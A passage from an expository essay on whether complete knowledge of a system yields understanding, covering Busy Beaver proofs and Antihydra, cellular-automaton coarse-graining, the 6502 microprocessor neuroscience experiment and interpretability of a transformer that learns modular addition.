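| 3 | 0 0 1 1 | Second | B |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 | First | A |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 | Second | B |

Computer scientists call the lines "states", so this is a two-state machine, although its complete state also includes the tape and the machine's position on it. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. No two-state machine that stops takes more steps than the one above, so S(2) = 6. S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107.

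No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will run for ever. People can still find individual values of S(n), just as they can settle individual cases of the halting problem.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that knowing some values of the Busy Beaver function S would settle famous questions. One 25-state machine looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It therefore runs for ever only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is true. A 748-state machine works through all the proofs that follow from a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. By a theorem of Gödel's, if those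 axioms are consistent, they can't prove that this machine runs for ever, so nobody can determine S(748) from them.

### Sorting 181 million machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this number is S(5), someone had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never stops. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. In 2022 Tristan Stérin started a website, bbchallenge.org, where volunteers, most of them without an academic post, worked on the problem together. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof.

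A five-state table has ten entries. Each can be an instruction to stop or one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations of digit, direction and next line, so there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. The proof fills in an entry only when the machine first reaches it. If a machine goes into a loop without ever using line E, for example, then a single proof covers every possible version of line E. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their lines, and most mirror images. That leaves 181,385,789 machines, which Blanchard and colleagues sort as follows:

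| Method | Machines | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Short simulation and a search for loops | 175,373,810 | 48,379,711 stop and 126,994,099 run for ever |
| Closed sets built from short strings of digits | 6,005,142 | Run for ever |
| Other closed sets | 6,617 | Run for ever |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | Stop |
| Conversion into a machine already solved | 24 | Run for ever |
| Individual proofs | 13 | Run for ever |

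A machine can loop without returning to exactly the same state. In many cases the same pattern recurs further along the tape, which also proves that the machine never stops.

The closed-set methods try to prove that a machine runs for ever. A program looks for a set of complete states that includes the starting state, that no step leads out of, and that contains no state in which the machine stops. If such a set exists, the machine can never leave it and so never stops. In the same way, a chess bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because it can move only to other white squares.

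One of the 13 machines that needed individual proofs is Skelet #1. It is named after the alias of Georgi Georgiev, whose 2003 program, by his count, left only 43 five-state machines unsolved. Skelet #1 goes into a loop after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need about 1.7 × 10^35 years to reach the loop, so the people who proved this must have found a shortcut.

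### Who understands the proof

Brady's proof of the four-state case, published in 1983, ended with a group of machines whose histories he had examined on long printouts. He wrote that he had determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would stop, and readers had to trust his judgment. The five-state proof consists of nearly 38,000 lines written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq also sorts the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to Blanchard and colleagues, anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121 lines that define the machines and state the theorem.

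A reader can learn from those 121 lines what the theorem is, but not why it is true. Understanding why requires the arguments behind the methods, which people wrote and other people can follow. Even then, a reader who understands why no machine with a closed set can stop may not know what a particular one of those six million machines does, just as someone who knows that the bishop will never reach a black square can't say where it will be after fifty moves.

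We understand the winning machine much better. Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that its table amounts to a short calculation, as the science journalist Brubaker recounts in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. The calculation starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the calculation stops. The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and so on, and the fifteenth, 12,284, is the first to leave a remainder of 2.

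Fourteen small calculations therefore replace 47 million steps. We can also use the same method to predict what the machine would do from other starting numbers. From 5, for example, it would stop at once. The machine's long run may have no deeper explanation than luck. If the remainders were random, the chance of getting through fourteen numbers without a remainder of 2 would be about 1 in 290, and researchers had tens of millions of machines to search.

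The gap between checking and understanding can be much larger. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 mathematicians used several proof checkers to verify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but still had months of work ahead to understand how it works.

### Six states and Antihydra

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to sort. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page the researchers maintain, listed 608 as still unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. An earlier version, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026), gives 1,314 for January.

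Simulation is often hopeless even for machines that stop. The current record holder takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. We know that the machine stops only because researchers found rules that skip almost all of those steps.

Antihydra, which mxdys picked out in June 2024, is a six-state machine that nobody has been able to predict. Researchers have reduced its table to a simple process. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half the current number, rounded down. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd number. The machine stops if the counter reaches −1.

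| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

So Antihydra stops only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 of these steps, about 275 billion, after which the counter stood above 137 billion.

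It also estimates the chance that the counter will ever come back down. Suppose odd and even numbers came up as randomly as heads and tails, and let P(n) be the chance that a counter at n ever reaches −1. The next number takes the counter to n + 2 or n − 1 with equal probability, so

P(n) = ½P(n + 2) + ½P(n − 1)

The solution is P(n) = r^(n+1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With the counter above 137 billion, the chance has more than 28 billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

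That makes it very likely that Antihydra runs for ever, but it isn't a proof, because the numbers aren't random. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a machine that provably never stops can have a 100 per cent chance of stopping under a bad probabilistic model.

Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1937. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number x with 3x + 1, every starting number eventually leads to 1. Brubaker explains that Antihydra does not encode this conjecture, though people often say it does. The conjecture is about all starting numbers, while Antihydra has only one, and as far as anyone knows, solving either problem would not automatically solve the other. They seem to be hard for similar reasons.

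Antihydra's numbers can be computed with a shortcut. If x = 2^t × q + r, then t steps turn x into 3^t × q plus the result of applying t steps to r, because the first part divides exactly by 2 each time. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg used this to write a program that finds the number after t steps in time almost proportional to t, whereas doing the additions one by one takes time proportional to t². The program reaches any given step faster, but this doesn't settle a question about all the steps.

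Busy beaver researchers use the name Cryptid for a machine that a simple rule describes completely, but whose halting depends on a mathematical problem that they believe to be very hard. The Russian news article *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) reported that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge had built an AI system that found compact rules for 11 more six-state machines and proved them in a form that a computer can check. Nobody knows whether those 11 machines stop.

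For most of the six million machines with closed sets, people can predict that the machine will run for ever but have never looked at what it does. Anyone can follow what Antihydra does, and can say that it would have stopped at the first number if it had started from an odd one, but nobody can prove whether it ever stops.

### Predicting machines from their number sequences

Busy beaver researchers analyse a machine's table and its run, whereas Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, tried to predict the behaviour of small machines from their results alone. They used Turing machines whose tape ends on the right and which stop by moving off that end. There are 2,985,984 such machines with three states.

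The researchers gave each machine the numbers from 0 to 20 as inputs and ran it for up to 1,000 steps on each. They read the digits left on the tape as a binary number and converted it to decimal. If a machine had not stopped on some inputs, they passed its other outputs to a Mathematica function that looks for a formula behind a sequence. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, ?, 18, 21, ?, 27, for example, it fills the gaps with 15 and 24. They did the same for the number of steps each machine took and the number of cells it used. They then ran the machines for longer to check the predicted values.

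After removing duplicates and mirror images, the researchers had 1,684 cases. In the first round, the formulas gave wrong values in 45 of them and missed values in another 108. The researchers then based the formulas on later values in each sequence and ran the machines for up to two million steps. This time the formulas made no wrong predictions and left only eight cases without a prediction, a success rate of about 99.5 per cent. Those eight machines eventually stopped, one of them after 894,481,409 steps.

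Zenil and colleagues tested only a random sample of 56 million four-state machines, although they write in the abstract that they covered these machines exhaustively too. They then kept the machines whose first results matched a function that smaller machines also compute, which favours simple behaviour. Their program failed to predict 69 of the 30,955 machines they tried it on. They call this a ".78 success rate", which must be a slip for 99.78 per cent.

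A correct prediction means that someone can get the answer without running the machine, at least for the inputs tested. A failure means much less. Zenil and colleagues print the results of one of the eight unpredicted machines, which begin 21, 43, 1,367, 2,735, 1,398,111, and they blame the failure on how fast these numbers grow. In binary they look quite different:

| Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|
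| 21 | 10 10 1 |
| 43 | 10 10 11 |
| 1,367 | 10 10 10 10 111 |
| 2,735 | 10 10 10 10 1111 |
| 1,398,111 | 10 10 10 10 10 10 10 10 11111 |

The number of 10s doubles at every second result, and the row of 1s at the end grows by one each time. All eleven numbers in the paper fit this pattern. If it continues, the twenty-first result has 4,117 binary digits, which a person writing one digit a second could write down in a little over an hour. Even the fastest of the eight machines needed 260,615 steps for its longest run.

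So this machine's results seem to have an excellent shortcut, which the software missed because it received the numbers in decimal. Zenil and colleagues noticed the same effect in another machine, whose outputs alternate 1s and 0s but look complicated in decimal. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how many small machines are irreducible. It does show that most machines of this size are easy to predict, as expected, since so few of them do anything complicated.

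### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that describes how the symbols change.

One of their examples is rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, and write 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. Then let rule 146 run for three steps:

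| Step | Row under rule 146 | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The coarse row follows rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. One step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

Rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only where there were five 1s in a row one step earlier. The five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. A block of three cells is therefore all 1s only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s three steps earlier, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

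Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a proposed coarse description only if coarsening the row and then applying the new rule always gave the same result as running the original machine and then coarsening. A computer can check this completely for blocks of three cells, because a block's state after three steps depends only on that block and the two blocks next to it, and these nine cells have 2^9 = 512 possible patterns.

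Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules work for every starting row and any number of steps, because the 512 checks cover every starting row and a rule that holds for any three steps also holds for the next three. Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can know whether such a prediction will keep working this generally without running the machine. Their objection applies to patterns that someone has merely noticed, such as those in their own experiment, but not to these rules.

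### What the coarser description loses

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap 0 and 1. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse description or their computers were too slow to find one. There is no set method for finding one, so they had to try different blocks and symbols. With two symbols, there are 65,534 ways to coarsen blocks of four cells, not counting those that give every block the same symbol, and about 4.3 billion for blocks of five.

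The 240 successes vary greatly in usefulness. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, 1 is a car, 0 is empty road, and a car moves to the right if the next cell is free. Their longer 2006 account, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, groups the cells into pairs and gives each pair one of three symbols, for no cars, one car or two. The coarse version shows where the traffic jams are but not which cell of a pair holds a single car, a detail that matters little for most purposes.

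With rule 146 the loss is much greater. A coarse 0 can stand for any of seven different blocks. Under rule 128 every finite run of 1s shrinks until it disappears, so the coarse row often ends up as all 0s. From then on, the coarse row correctly predicts only that no block will consist of three 1s, while rule 146 may go on producing complicated patterns.

Rule 110 has a trivial coarse description. It replaces each block of five cells with 1 if the block is 01010 and with 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse row after the first is all 0s. Another description drops only details that make no difference in the long run. With blocks of 12 cells, it reduces the 4,096 possible blocks to 2,965 symbols, but the result is as complicated as the original.

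In 2006, Israeli and Goldenfeld also argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough, because rules at large scales tend to be very simple. This may be true, but rule 110 shows that a coarse description can be exact and still contain nothing people want to know.

### Whether there is always a better level

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Sornette (2025) uses this work to argue that Wolfram's idea of irreducibility is misleading. "Complexity and unpredictability depend on the level of description," he writes. Nobody can follow all the air molecules in a room, but their pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. He concludes that irreducibility isn't absolute, and that it reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables.

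He is right that a machine may be unpredictable in one description and predictable in another, but his conclusion assumes that the right variables always exist. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results don't support that assumption. They found no such variables for 16 rules, and for rule 110 they found only descriptions that are trivial or nearly as detailed as the original. Brubaker notes that nothing guarantees a simple high-level description for every Turing machine, although the most notable five- and six-state machines have had one. That pattern may partly reflect which machines people have managed to analyse.

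A good description may also exist but be impossible to find in practice. Israeli and Goldenfeld's search became impractical with blocks of only a few cells because it required too much computation, and a computer's memory has billions of bits.

The comparison with a gas also fails when a single digit decides whether a program stops, because we can't tell whether it will stop from a coarse description that merges states with different values of that digit.

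Even the right level of description may not be enough. Researchers have reduced Antihydra from a table of instructions and an endless tape to two numbers and a simple rule, but they still can't prove whether one of those numbers, a counter, will ever reach −1.

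## Experiments on a processor whose every transistor is known

Busy beaver researchers had to discover the descriptions that make machines like Antihydra easier to follow, but chip designers build such descriptions in from the start, which is why engineers can understand a processor with thousands of parts. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to understand a chip without the designers' knowledge. They applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a chip whose complete state they could read at every moment, and learned very little about how it works.

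### From photographs to a simulator

The processor was the MOS 6502, which a small team designed in the 1970s. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used it, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip. They dissolved the casings of several 6502s in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through microscopes in 72 sections, totalling 342 million pixels. They then traced the wires with the help of software and listed which transistors connect to which.

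A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and a high voltage at one terminal connects the other two. The list has 3,510 of these switches. The chip has another 1,018 transistors that only pull a wire up to the supply voltage when nothing else pulls it down. The group could not photograph the layer that marks these transistors, so they inferred them from the rest of the circuit. Their inferences must be at least very nearly right, because a simulator based on the list runs commercial video games.

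The simulator computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of the chip's operation. The Atari's processor ran at about 1.2 million clock cycles a second. The simulator runs at 1,000, so it takes about 20 minutes to simulate one second of a game.

### What an engineer knows about the same chip

To an engineer, the 6502 is a machine that repeats a short cycle. It fetches the next instruction from memory, decodes it by switching on the parts of the chip the instruction needs, and carries it out. Many instructions move a number between memory and one of the chip's registers, or send numbers through an adder. The registers a programmer has to know about hold only seven bytes.

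Here is a program of seven numbers that adds 5 and 3. The accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic:

| Numbers in memory | What the chip does | Accumulator afterwards | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169, 5 | Puts 5 in the accumulator | 5 | 2 |
| 24 | Sets the carry digit to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 105, 3 | Adds 3 and the carry digit | 8 | 2 |
| 133, 128 | Stores the result at address 128 | 8 | 3 |

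Anyone can use this table to follow the program and work out what a different program would do. If the programmer left out the 24, for example, the carry digit might still be 1 from an earlier addition, which would make the result 9. Following the same nine cycles transistor by transistor would take more than 31,000 readings, even at one reading per transistor per cycle.

The adder has a simple structure of eight one-digit adders in a row. Each receives one binary digit of each number and a carry from its neighbour on the right, and returns one digit of the sum and a new carry. When the inputs are 5 and 3 (0101 and 0011 in binary), the rightmost adder receives 1 and 1, so it returns 0 and carries 1. The next two each receive a single 1 and a carry, so they also return 0 and carry 1. The fourth receives only the carry and returns 1. The result is 1000, or 8.

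A one-digit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A NAND gate, for instance, returns 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Its output wire connects to ground through two transistors in a row, so the output drops to 0 only when both are on. Otherwise, one of the 1,018 extra transistors pulls it up to 1.

This hierarchy greatly reduces the checking needed. The whole adder has 17 input digits, including the first carry, which gives 2^17 = 131,072 possible inputs. A one-digit adder has three input digits and only eight possible inputs. Someone who has checked those eight cases and seen how the carries connect knows that the whole adder works and can stop thinking about gates, just as a programmer who knows that the chip adds correctly can stop thinking about the adder. Each level is a coarse-graining of the one below. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for such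 descriptions of cellular automata, often without finding a useful one, whereas the designers of the 6502 arranged the transistors so that useful ones would exist.

The higher levels are reliable only within the limits the designers intended. The official manual defines 151 of the 256 possible instruction codes, and someone who knows only the manual can't predict what the others do. Code 165 (10100101 in binary) loads a number into the accumulator, and 166 (10100110) loads one into a register called X. The undefined code 167 (10100111) has the final 1s of both, and it loads a number into both registers at once. This happens because the decoder recognises patterns of digits instead of whole codes.

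Someone can also understand the chip without understanding every program that runs on it. An engineer who knows what each transistor is for could program a 6502 with enough memory to follow Antihydra's rule and still not know whether the program would ever stop.

### Sorting and breaking transistors

Jonas and Kording first analysed the chip's wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for maps of brains. The algorithm sorts units into types according to which other units they connect to and how far away those units are. They ran it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One type contained the transistors that store digits. Two others consisted mostly of transistors that turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, and another controlled how the registers connect to a shared set of wires.

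These groups are real, but Jonas and Kording could identify their functions only because they already understood the chip. Someone who didn't understand it might have concluded that the chip contains several kinds of switch, although all the transistors the algorithm sorted are physically the same kind. The wiring list was still essential because the simulator depends on it.

Next, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, still got far enough to draw their first picture:

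| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The numbers add up to 3,511 transistors, one more than the chip has. Jonas and Kording don't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect their argument.

When damage to a part of the brain takes away one ability and leaves others intact, neuroscientists often infer that this part is responsible for that ability. The same reasoning would wrongly label some of the 186 transistors as Donkey Kong transistors, because the chip has no parts for particular games, which are programs in memory. Suppose Pitfall is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction before its first picture. Breaking a transistor that only this instruction needs will stop only Pitfall, although the transistor would do the same job in any other program that used the instruction.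 The 1,565 transistors that could be broken without harm may still be needed later in a game.

The results also depend on how a transistor fails. Jonas and Kording left each disabled transistor permanently on. In a NAND gate, this makes the output the opposite of the other input. If they had left the transistor permanently off, as if they had removed it, the output would always have been 1. A transistor could therefore be essential in one experiment but not in the other.

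### The biologist and the radio

Jonas and Kording took their inspiration from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002). Lazebnik had noticed that the more facts his colleagues discovered about how cells die, the less they seemed to understand the process. His mathematics teacher had recommended testing a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

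The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them finds that the music stops without a long metal object and names it the Most Important Component. A student then finds radios that play without it but need a graphite object. They argue over which object matters until someone discovers a switch that determines which one a radio needs. The two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists can't learn this from a list of parts whose removal stops the music.

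The biologists can repair the radio if one part has visibly burned out. They probably can't if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because these parts look normal and have the right connections. Lazebnik was almost certain that a trained repairer could fix it. Engineers describe circuits in a standard language that includes quantities, so they can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of a device they have never seen. He didn't test this, and his own radio stayed broken, partly, he wrote, because its diagram was lost.

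Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. All the computers that show no picture have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to show a picture, but she doesn't know how the card produces one.

### Signals that look like brain activity

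Neurons send short electrical pulses, and neuroscientists often look for neurons whose pulse rate depends on what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a pulse, and compared each transistor's recent activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. The activity of a few transistors was strongly related to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has any direct connection with pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the activity depended on the stage of the game. For example, if a game shows a dark screen while it sets up its memory, any transistor that is busy during the set-up will seem to respond to darkness.

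They also looked at 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Although almost every pair seemed unrelated, treating all 64 as independent gave very wrong predictions of how many would switch on at the same time.

A one-digit adder shows how this can happen. When there is no incoming carry, the sum digit is A ⊕ B, the same operation as in rule 90. If A and B are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help anyone guess the sum, so every pair among the three digits looks unrelated. But any two of them determine the third. A, B and their sum form only 000, 011, 101 and 110, while three independent random digits would form all eight combinations equally often. Neuroscientists have also found weak relationships between pairs of neurons and strong ones in larger groups, and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact. In the chip, very simple interactions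 are enough to produce this pattern.

Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, as an electrode or a brain scanner does with neurons. The averages rose and fell in rhythms that differed from region to region and looked much like recordings from a brain. These rhythms were by-products of the chip repeating its operations, and their frequencies reveal little about how information moves through the chip.

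They used the averages to look for influences between regions with a method called Granger causality. It counts region X as influencing region Y if Y's future is easier to predict from the past of both regions than from Y's past alone. Some of the results were right and others were wrong:

| Result | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status digits | Yes |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Yes |
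| Two parts of the decoder influence each other (Donkey Kong) | No, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | No, it does |

Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told from these results which ones to believe.

Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors at once and reduced their activity in Space Invaders to six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the wire that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The discovery was real, but it relied on help that no one would have with an unknown machine. They recognised the signals by comparing them with 25 others whose purpose they knew, and they chose six by hand because it gave the results that were easiest to interpret. The clock and the memory wire also explain very little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

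### Repair, replacement and Marr's three levels

Whether the methods failed depends on what counts as understanding, and Jonas and Kording discuss several standards. One, which they take from Lazebnik, is that people understand a system if they can repair it. This is a useful practical test, but people can sometimes pass it without understanding the system, as the biologists do when they replace a burnt part with an intact one.

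Another standard for understanding a part of a system is being able to describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between well enough to replace it with an artificial part. Meeting this standard is better evidence that someone can simulate the part than that they understand it. The simulator could already replace the entire chip, apart from its speed, and someone could build it from the wiring list and the behaviour of a single transistor without knowing that the chip contains an adder. Similarly, a table of all 131,072 inputs and their results could replace the adder, even if the person who installed it had never noticed that the results are sums.

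The third standard comes from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. For addition in the 6502, they look like this:

| Level | Question | Answer for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow, and how does it represent the information? | It adds binary digits and passes each carry to the left |
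| Physical | How do its parts carry out these steps? | Transistors connect and disconnect wires |

A person who adds on paper solves the same problem by similar steps, but with a different physical system. The replacement table solves the same problem without those steps. Jonas and Kording had every physical detail of the processor, but with their methods they learned hardly anything about the problems it was solving or the steps it used.

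That is strong evidence that complete data isn't enough for understanding, at least with these methods. But engineers do understand the chip, so the result doesn't show that people can't. Jonas and Kording write that the problem lies in neuroscientists' current approaches, not in their abilities.

### Objections to the experiment

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some neuroscientists told him they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016).

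One weakness of the experiments is that starting a video game uses many parts of the chip at once, so it is a poor way to find out what any one of them does. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the controls. Jonas and Kording accept that breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. They kept to the games because neuroscientists can't load a program of their choice into an animal. This restriction is fair for a test of brain research, but it makes the chip look harder to understand than it is for someone who can program it.

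The selection of methods also leaves out an important one, direct stimulation. Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that neuroscientists can stimulate small groups of neurons directly and see what happens. On the chip, an experimenter could set the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with gates and larger circuits. Benster argues that the results, together with the wiring list, might lead to the hierarchy that engineers know.

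This seems right, and it would be quick for a part the size of the adder. At one input per clock cycle, even the slow simulator could go through all 131,072 inputs in a little over two minutes. It is harder to find out which of the 3,510 transistors belong to the adder and which wires are its inputs. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) likewise concludes that the experiment lacked a theory of which structures do what, not data.

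The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison with the brain was "provocative, but misleading". Small teams design chips to exact specifications, while brains evolved and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. A chip can run many programs without changing its wiring, whereas learning changes the connections in a brain. Brain damage often has subtler effects than a game failing to start. Benster describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed neurons in an area of the zebrafish brain that seemed important for swimming, and the fish swam more often.

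Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is deterministic, has far fewer parts than a brain, and allows any experiment they like. Sejnowski still has a good point about programs, because a search for Donkey Kong in the chip's wiring can't succeed, while what an animal has learned does lie partly in its neural connections. His objections limit what the experiment can show about brains. They matter much less for whether people can understand a fully specified machine, since the 6502 is one whether or not it resembles a brain.

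### Later tests on known systems

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Lindsay agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems they can observe completely, but she prefers trained networks to chips. Trained networks resemble brains more closely, and nobody knows in advance how they work. She considers this lack of knowledge an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may unconsciously steer their analysis towards it. She would test an explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments, rather than by comparing it with a designer's diagram. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

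Lindsay's team has also found a parallel to the transistors whose activity seemed tuned to a certain brightness. In a network trained on images, some units became active only for particular objects, but these units were unrelated to the network's overall ability to recognise things, as she explained in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*.

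*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested a different method. Neuroscientists often judge which artificial network is the best model of a brain area by how well its activity predicts recordings from that area. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew, and compared it with six candidates. One had the same design but had usually started its training from different random values. The data had no noise, so the correct design should have been easy to identify.

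For most layers of the networks, the correct design had the best score, but for several layers a wrong design did. In one case, a design with feedback loops scored best for a network that had none, so a neuroscientist who relied on the method would have inferred connections that didn't exist. A second common method, which compares overall patterns of activity, gave the correct design the highest score every time, though some wrong designs came close.

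## Research on neural networks whose every weight is known

Han and colleagues knew the design of every network they compared, but a design doesn't specify what a network has learned. Engineers choose the number of units, the connections between them and the training method. Training then sets the weights, usually starting from random values, by repeatedly making small changes to reduce the network's errors. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

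Engineers can explain the 6502 microprocessor because its designers arranged the transistors into adders and registers. A neural network's weights are set by a training algorithm, so there is no designer who chose them and could explain them.

The state of a neural network is easy to read. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the numbers that the units pass on, called activations, change with every input. Researchers who run a network themselves can save every weight and activation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers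 writes that we can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, but he expects that working out its goals and its models of the world from those facts will take decades.

### Addition on five clocks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it produces its results. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave an unusually complete explanation of one small network. The network's task was to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the correct answer is 37.

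The network was a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It had one layer with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. These dimensions imply about 227,000 weights. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, going through the same set 40,000 times. It soon answered the training questions perfectly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly too.

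The network turned out to add the two numbers by something like reading a clock, whereas a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand goes round and starts again. The network uses five clocks, each with 113 marks and its own multiplier k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52). On each clock, the number n sits at the mark equal to the remainder when k × n is divided by 113.

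On clock 14, for example, 100 is at mark 44, because 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44, and 50 is at mark 22. Turning the hand by both amounts takes it to mark 66, the position of 37.

The network represents each position by a cosine and a sine. If w_k = 2πk/113, the angle of the number n on clock k is w_k n, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The first set of weights turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b.
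2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the position of the sum. If x and y are the angles of a and b on one clock, this step relies on two identities taught in school:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

3. For every possible answer c, the last set of weights computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and adds up the results from the five clocks. The network's answer is the c with the highest total.

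The cosine of 0 is 1, its largest possible value, so the correct answer gets the highest score on every clock. A single clock would separate it only narrowly from some wrong answers. If all five clocks count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network, three of the possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows:

| Answer | Clock 14 | Clock 35 | Clock 41 | Clock 42 | Clock 52 | Total |
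|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

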